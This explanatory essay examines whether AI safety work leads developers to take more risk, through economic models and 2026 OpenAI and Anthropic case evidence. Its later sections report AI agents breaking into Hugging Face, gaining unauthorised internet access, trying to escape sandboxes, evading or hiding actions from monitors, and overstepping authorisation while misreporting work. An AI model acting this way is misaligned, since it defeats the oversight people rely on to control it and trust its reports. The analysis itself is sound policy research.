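A method that makes an AI system safer may lead its developer to build or release a more capable one sooner. For example, developers make chatbots more reliable by training them on people's ratings of their answers. A company that would have kept a powerful but erratic model in the laboratory may instead sell it to millions of people after this training. Each answer is then less likely to do harm, but the model gives far more answers, and a more capable model can do worse things.

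### A developer that holds back

In Trammell's model, a developer's "activity" is how capable an AI system it builds and how widely it deploys that system. Nearly everyone would rather live without such a system than suffer a disaster, so whether safety work backfires depends mostly on whether fear of disaster makes the developer choose far less activity than it otherwise would.

The usual reply to Trammell is that AI developers aren't holding back much and perhaps never will. If they are already going as fast as they can, better safety methods can't lead them to go faster, so none of the safety benefit is lost.

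In the earlier example, where life without the system is worth 1 and activity can't exceed 9, Trammell's formula implies that doubling safety work from 2 to 4 lowers a careful developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 0.61 to 0.47. A reckless developer that ignores the danger keeps activity at 9 in both cases, so its chance rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

Safety work may do the most good when the least careful developer uses it. If a safety method is slow or expensive, careful companies may adopt it and fall behind while reckless ones skip it and take the lead. A fast, inexpensive method is less likely to have this effect.

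Trammell doesn't claim to know how strong compensation is in AI. He guesses that developers show little restraint now but could show much more once one of them can build a system that offers enormous benefits at a large risk. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), by July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, but no company felt able to slow down alone. Although safety work can't undo restraint that companies want but don't practise, Trammell's worry becomes more serious if they begin to practise it.

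Safety research could help by reducing disagreement about the danger. Suppose three companies can build the same system, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and any company that estimates the chance at below 5% will release it. If their estimates are 3%, 10% and 20%, the most optimistic company releases the system. Research that measured the danger well would bring all three estimates close to 10%, and none would release it. Much technical safety work helps people judge risks as well as reduce them.

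### The dangerous valley

A developer can make things worse by releasing a system it would otherwise have kept back, even if the system is no more capable than before. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. A system in the valley is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

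Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a successful release and lose 40 in a disaster, while society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 40 or lose 1,000. On average, the developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below about 4%.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Everyone's expected gain from release |
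|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.5 | −220 |
| 15% | 2.5 | −116 |
| 10% | 5 | −64 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 8.8 |

A method that cuts the chance from 25% to 10% does harm here, because the developer now releases a system it would otherwise have held back. The same method does good if the chance starts at 15%, since the developer would have released the system anyway. A method that cuts the chance to 3% is worth having whatever the starting chance.

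Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could backfire, listed roughly from most to least expected harm. The dangerous valley comes third. The first two are alignment work that speeds up capabilities, for example by making AI more useful and so more attractive to invest in, and alignment work that gives people a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues are confident that governments and funders can limit all four problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial overall.

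Progress on alignment has already changed how some experts see the danger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate may be right, but if a developer made the same revision and was wrong, it would take far more risk than it meant to.

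### Racing for a prize

Competition gives a developer another reason to trade added safety for performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) study this in their *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, built with the research group Modeling Cooperation. Each firm in the model chooses among possible systems, and the better-performing ones are less safe. A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, but firms then move to riskier, higher-performing systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

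A small example shows how this could happen. Two equal firms race for a prize worth 1. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same rule in a related model. Only the winner releases its system, and the chance of no disaster is e^(−p/S), where p is the winner's performance and S is safety work. A disaster costs each firm 1 and wipes out the prize.

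When both firms have performance p, one more unit of performance raises a firm's chance of winning by about 1/(4p). If that firm wins, the extra unit also lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by a proportion of 1/S. The firm has an even chance of winning, and a disaster would leave it 2 worse off than the prize would, so its loss from the added danger is ½ × 2 × 1/S, or 1/S. Both firms therefore raise performance until 1/(4p) equals 1/S, at p = S/4.

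Suppose also that performance above 10 is too expensive to pursue even if it were safe. Trager and colleagues call this limit the performance boundary.

| Safety work S | Each firm's performance | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 160 | 10 | 0.94 |

Safety work has no effect on risk until the firms reach the boundary. Until then, each doubling of safety work leads both firms to double their performance, and each still has an even chance of winning. If S were 20 and both kept their performance at 1, the chance of no disaster would be 0.95 and both would be better off. But each would be tempted to overtake the other. A firm without a rival would win the prize at any level of performance and could use all the added safety to reduce risk.

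Careless firms reach the boundary at a lower S. If firms lost only the prize in a disaster, each would choose a performance of S/2 and reach the boundary when S was 20. Doubling S to 40 would then raise their chance of avoiding disaster from 0.61 to 0.78, but it would not raise the chance for the more careful pair in the table. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the full model that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, and that small improvements may encourage recklessness in companies that are somewhat careful.

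In the example, extra risk-taking cancels out the safety gain but does not raise overall risk. Modeling Cooperation says that a net rise is possible in the full model but "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A net rise requires a breakthrough that helps at every level of performance, and a particular formula for how performance decides the winner. Trammell's developer, by contrast, easily ends up with more risk than before. This may be partly because his developer can begin by doing nothing, with no risk. A firm that stays out of a race still faces danger from its rival's system, so it has less safety to lose.

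The boundary may move. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement could encourage researchers to develop technology that makes higher performance affordable. Firms would then give up some of the added safety, though probably less than if they had started far below the boundary.

### Rivals that can slow down together

In the prize race, each firm chooses one level of performance, so neither can reward the other for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

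In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose that the risk of disaster jumps to a constant rate λ as soon as AI outruns safety. Then:

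- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep pacing. By racing together they add that much to the growth of their profits, which is worth more to them than avoiding the risk.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a race can't last. A leader that slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, but it escapes a larger risk.
- In between, both racing and pacing can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

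With α at 2 and β at 1, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their own illustrations, and λ at 0.45, the result depends on how fast safety advances:

| Speed of safety progress g | Pacing can last if λ is at least | Racing can last if λ is at most | Outcome when λ is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms that pace grow almost as fast as firms that race. In the prize race, by contrast, better safety leads each firm to push harder.

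However, faster safety progress doesn't always rule out a race. Suppose the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between AI and safety knowledge. As g approaches 1, racing opens the gap so slowly that a firm gains very little safety by slowing down. With the α and β above and the paper's discount rate of 3, racing can last at any g below 1 if each unit of gap adds no more than 4 to the risk rate. Faster safety progress would still delay a disaster. If each unit of gap adds 3, the median time until a racing pair has one rises from about 1 unit of time when g is 0.5 to about 7 when g is 0.99.

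### Why the two models disagree

Like firms at the performance boundary, firms that race in Fudenberg and Koh's model are already at top speed, so they can't respond to better safety by going faster. Firms that pace do speed up when safety improves, so they compensate in one sense, but safety knowledge covers everything they add and the risk stays at zero. In the prize race, every gain in performance reduces safety, so firms have no risk-free level to settle at.

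The payoffs also affect whether firms race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and may catch up, whereas the loser of the prize race gets nothing. Each firm can also threaten to race if the other does. In the middle range of risk, this threat can keep both pacing instead of racing.

Real AI companies seem to fall between the two models. They earn money continuously and release new systems often, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, but nobody knows of a capability level below which the risk is zero. If some danger remains at every level, firms that advance in step with safety may still add to the total risk. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, so firms in their model can't cut their own safety research when outsiders do more.

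Companies also can't see each other's unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm learns what its rival has developed, during which the rival can secretly race and build a lead. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. For the table's row with g at 0.6, if a unit of time is a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about three weeks when λ is 0.45 and up to about ten months when λ is 0.75. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater.

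In Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, so the firms have less room to cooperate. Rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and even further if each is slow to notice that the other has stopped.

### A weak rule on one company

Government safety rules can also backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

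In a simplified version of one of their examples, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and the two companies split it equally. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875 after costs. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the general-purpose company can add nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the specialist will add all the safety itself. The specialist then barely breaks even, the general-purpose company earns 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

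The drop is small here, but any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would also reduce safety in this example. With a minimum of 0.38, the product would be 24% less safe than with no rule. This is crowding out rather than risk compensation.

The remedy is to regulate both companies. If the general-purpose company has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without the rules. They couldn't get this result by agreement alone, because each would be tempted to cut its spending once the other had committed. A minimum for the specialist also can't backfire if it is at least the level the companies would reach anyway, though a regulator may not know that level.

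The argument applies less well to a company that sells its AI both to thousands of specialists and directly to the public, because it has a reputation to protect and can't count on every specialist to make up for its neglect. In a version with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields.

### Losing the warnings

Safety work may also prevent the small accidents that make people careful, much as a levee stops the small floods that keep people prepared. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this give companies commercial reasons to spend more on safety, and they alarm governments and the public. Some people who want stronger AI regulation argue that charities shouldn't pay for work that mainly prevents visible incidents, because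 fewer incidents would mean less pressure for government action. They think such work might do no good in the long run and could even do harm.

Supporters of this argument accept that it holds only while AI systems are too weak to take control. After that, a failure could be the catastrophe itself rather than a warning.

Even before then, the argument holds only if the response to warnings is very effective. Suppose a safety method halves the chance of a later catastrophe, from 10% to 5%, and also halves the chance of an earlier warning incident, from 80% to 40%. If a warning leads governments to remove three quarters of the remaining danger, the overall chance of catastrophe is 4% without the method and 3.5% with it. In this example, the method does harm only if the response to a warning would remove more than about 83% of the danger. People's responses are often weaker than that and short-lived,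 as when American households buy flood insurance after a flood.

Withdrawing charitable money might not produce many more warnings, because companies want to avoid embarrassing incidents and would probably do much of the work themselves. This is a better reason for charities to fund other things, such as research that companies have little incentive to do. A controlled test in which a model misbehaves can also warn people without hurting anyone, though politicians may take a real break-in more seriously.

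### Stopping developers from using up the added safety

A cap on capability works like an artificial performance boundary. In the prize race, if a regulator capped performance at 5 and S was 40, the chance of no disaster would be 0.88 instead of 0.78. The firms would lose nothing from the cap because the prize is fixed. In Trammell's model, where capability is valuable in itself, a cap can greatly reduce payoffs. In the earlier example, with S at 20, lowering the cap from 9 to 3 raises the chance of no disaster from 0.64 to 0.86, but it cuts the developer's expected payoff from 6.38 to 3.44. If we count outsiders who would lose 5 in a disaster, the combined payoff also falls, from 9.56 to 7.75. A cap should therefore rise as safety improves, as it does in effect when firms pace.

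Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block any release that carries more risk than society will accept. This addresses the dangerous valley, and unlike a fixed cap, it doesn't hold back a system that is both capable and safe. They also want to limit how many companies can release dangerous systems, for example by protecting trained models from theft. One reckless company with a stolen model could undo the others' restraint.

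A regulator can't enforce a licence without a way to measure risk. Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it might fail, don't make the system safer by themselves, so they give the developer no added safety to offset by taking more risk. If they show that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer has a reason to slow down. But they can also reassure a developer that was too cautious, leading it to take more risk. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors and warn that serious problems may be hard to detect, so a good result shouldn't count as proof of safety. Outside evaluators who work inside a company have another use, according to Fudenberg and Koh. They reveal progress before release, which shortens the delay that makes secret racing attractive.

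A company may also be able to slow its rivals by promising to go slower itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. When the market is large enough, the firms in the model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down too. It is hard to make that commitment convincing if the company can quietly drop it later.

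Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the computing power of an AI developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made disaster more likely. But a large enough subsidy made a safe outcome almost certain, because the rivals could no longer compete and the favoured developer could concentrate on safety.

Trammell suggests choosing safety methods that mainly help with systems at about the level developers already planned to release. In the prize race with S at 20, a method that doubled safety at every level would lead both firms to raise their performance from 5 to 10, and the risk wouldn't change. If the method worked only up to a performance of 5, the firms would stay there, because they would lose its protection by going further. The chance of no disaster would rise from 0.78 to 0.88. Modeling Cooperation likewise lists safety improvements that don't scale with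 performance among those that reduce risk.

But developers will eventually build stronger systems, and someone has to work out how to make them safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace can advance only because safety knowledge keeps extending to more capable systems. Trammell also notes that fewer people may be working on the safety of systems that are years away, so outside work on them is less likely to replace something companies would have done themselves. Funding only methods for today's systems would therefore be a mistake, even if those methods are the hardest for developers to use to justify going faster.

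## Have AI developers used safety measures as grounds to move faster?

A developer compensates for a safeguard when it releases a model or starts a training run that it would otherwise have held back. The safeguard makes things worse overall only if total risk is also higher than it would have been without it. Both claims are hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened without the safeguard.

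Suppose a released model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year without a safeguard and a 0.5% chance with one. The company releases the model with the safeguard. If it would have released the model on the same day without the safeguard, the safeguard cut the first year's risk by three quarters. If it would have waited six months and then released the model unprotected, the first year's risk would have been 1%, so the safeguard halved it. If it would never have released the model, the safeguard added half a percentage point of risk. Outsiders can't tell from the release which case applies.

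Researchers could estimate the effect of seat-belt laws because some states had them and others didn't. AI is harder to study this way because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each new model differs from the last in many ways besides its safeguards. The order of events is therefore some of the best evidence we have. If a company says beforehand that it won't release a model without a certain safeguard, waits, and goes ahead once the safeguard is ready, the safeguard probably permitted the release rather than merely accompanying it.

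### Chatbots trained on people's ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They adjust the first model until its answers score well. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022.

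Christiano responded to the charge that safety research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped up AI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money. He thought that avoiding RLHF would have kept AI less useful for a while, but that people would have underestimated AI for longer and later progress would have been more abrupt. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

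A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once he realised that the critic was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200 to $500 billion in 2023, which made the increase only 2% to 5%. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

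They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on its own highest-rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano said head-to-head tests showed a real but modest gain, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which observers guessed had not gone through RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as it did.

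RLHF probably brought forward the arrival of a popular chatbot but wasn't essential to it, since companies had other ways to make models behave and strong reasons to try them. Its effect on total risk is much less clear. ChatGPT's earlier release sped up investment and rivalry, but it also let researchers study how RLHF fails sooner. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did no good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. That applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the case for his work depends on whether the earlier timing increased the benefit more than the harm.

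### Safety research as a reason not to slow down

Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Some people extend this idea to argue against any slowdown. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the argument in *Against racing to AGI*, researchers need powerful models to study and may also be able to use them as research assistants, so slower AI progress would mean slower safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion, partly because they expect a race to make safety research less likely to succeed.

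Developers can also cite good safety results as a reason to keep scaling up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written of solid evidence that "we can manage these misalignments while scaling up". *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes him approvingly. One basis for this optimism is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to draw out deception or sabotage. A separate model then scores the conversations. Scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially during 2025, though Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

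None of this shows that a safety result changed a company's plans. A company that wants to build bigger models will quote encouraging safety results, and would probably find other reasons if it had none. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release models leads companies to build better safety tools. If he is right, researchers who found faster releases alongside better tools could mistake this pattern for risk compensation.

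Promises of future safety work are weaker grounds for speed, because the work may never happen. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and promised the team behind the plan 20% of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise.

### Rules that make safeguards a condition of release

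Some companies have written rules specifying which safeguards a model needs before they will develop or release it. Under such a rule, better safeguards are meant to let a company release more capable models. This would not necessarily increase risk, because the company could advance only as far as its safeguards covered, like the firms that pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But risk would rise if the rule required too little or the company overrated its safeguards.

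Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in February 2026 that a rewrite had dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The mention of competitors suggests that the change was a response to rivalry rather than to better safeguards, and so was not risk compensation. The new rule may even leave less room for compensation. Under the old rule, a better safeguard could have allowed Anthropic to continue when it would otherwise have stopped. A company level with its rivals can now continue either way, so a better safeguard simply makes its models safer. But if Anthropic would have kept the old promise, dropping it adds risk.

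Anthropic still held back a model after the rewrite. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, which draws on the news agency AFP, reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws. In June it released a version derived from Mythos under tighter restrictions. The restrictions probably made that release possible, though other things may have changed in those two months.

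The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates how dangerous a model's abilities are and requires stronger safeguards at higher ratings. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

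On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It now judged them good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. We would expect this order of events if the safeguards permitted the release, at least on that date. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks and added monitors that can stop an agent if it does something unauthorised. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

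Other improvements came with the release but do not seem to have been a reason for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions that Astra applies age limits more consistently for users under 18 and is harder to hijack with instructions hidden in web pages. These changes are useful, but there is no sign that OpenAI would have withheld Astra without them.

The published figures can't show whether the release raised total risk, but they do show how much added risk the safeguards could offset. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests therefore got past Astra's refusals about a fifth as often (8.5% against 41%). If attackers switched from Sol to Astra, expected harm would rise only if the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage from each success, grew more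 than 4.8-fold. That is possible, since Astra is much better at finding flaws and discovered two previously unknown ones during a single evaluation. But refusals are only one layer of protection, and Astra may also help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

One of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the company found that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that these results came mostly from tests with such instructions and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break restrictions. So OpenAI either didn't treat readable reasoning as a strict condition of release or set a standard low enough for Astra to pass.

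### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026, which is evidence that developers don't always use safeguards to move faster. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training to strengthen its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again.

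| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its latest models, after the July break-in | Two weeks | Better isolated test environments, wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training of its most capable models, after the September incident | 11 days | No internet access, repairs to newly found flaws |
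| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to the "great cost and delays" of these measures and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, the company could do about 17% less of this work.

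The pauses also show that safety problems can hold OpenAI back, and compensation is possible only when they do. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments during the September pause. They found previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after repairing them. If those tests had taken two months, training might have stopped for that long, and better tools for finding flaws would then have let OpenAI resume sooner. But a company under pressure might have resumed after 11 days with the flaws still there, in which case the tools only made training safer.

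The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its safeguards for released products, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Outside checks before the restart would have made it less likely that OpenAI was relying on a faulty safeguard.

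GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a clearer case of restraint, since OpenAI gave up the release. In late September, OpenAI said the model had improved in some ways but wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Veja quotes Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the company holds the models it releases to an extremely high safety standard. However, an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about keeping its customers might have made the same decision.

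Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model is again rated Critical for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded to these ratings with more monitoring and stricter filters, which may have allowed the release, as Astra's safeguards did in September.

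EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut the model's price when it introduced stricter cyber safeguards. Cheaper models attract more use, which increases exposure. But nothing suggests that OpenAI had kept prices high until the safeguards were ready, and the new model needs less computing power for the same work, so the safeguards don't seem to have prompted the price cut.

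At least at OpenAI, then, safety did limit training and releases in the second half of 2026, usually for a few weeks at a time. Compensation could have happened during those weeks, but an offset can't be calculated from the public record. To make that possible, a company would have to record, before a safeguard was ready, what it would do without it and for how long. It would also have to estimate the risk with and without the safeguard, and let outside auditors check both. Another good test would be how the company behaves when a safeguard fails after a release. If the safeguard was really a condition of release, the company should withdraw the model, or at least the affected features, until it repairs the fault.

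### Users who check less

Users can also offset part of a safeguard's benefit. Someone who trusts an AI agent may stop checking its work, much as a driver with partial automation may start looking at a phone. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its tasks and the user catches 60% of the mistakes, so that 0.8% of tasks end in harm. A safeguard that halves the number of mistakes cuts this to 0.4% if the user stays as careful as before, but the benefit disappears if the user then catches only 20%. Very careful users can lose the benefit through a smaller drop in vigilance. Someone who caught 90% of mistakes before the safeguard would lose all of it by catching 80% afterward.

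Halving the mistakes is a realistic example. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. But the simulation compared the two agents on the same tasks, so it can't show whether people watch Astra less closely.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards also depend on people paying attention. When a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. This could focus people's attention when it matters most. However, OpenAI expects the monitors to stop some legitimate work too, and users who have seen many false alarms may start approving actions without reading them.

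Comparing new users with experienced ones would not be enough to measure the effect. Experienced users may check less because they have learned which tasks are safe to leave unchecked, and people who distrust agents may stop using them. A company could instead give the safer agent to randomly chosen users, tell them about the improvement, plant harmless mistakes in both groups' work and count how many each group catches. If users caught 60% of the old agent's mistakes but only 40% of the safer one's, harm in the example would fall to 0.6% of tasks instead of 0.4%, an offset of 50%.
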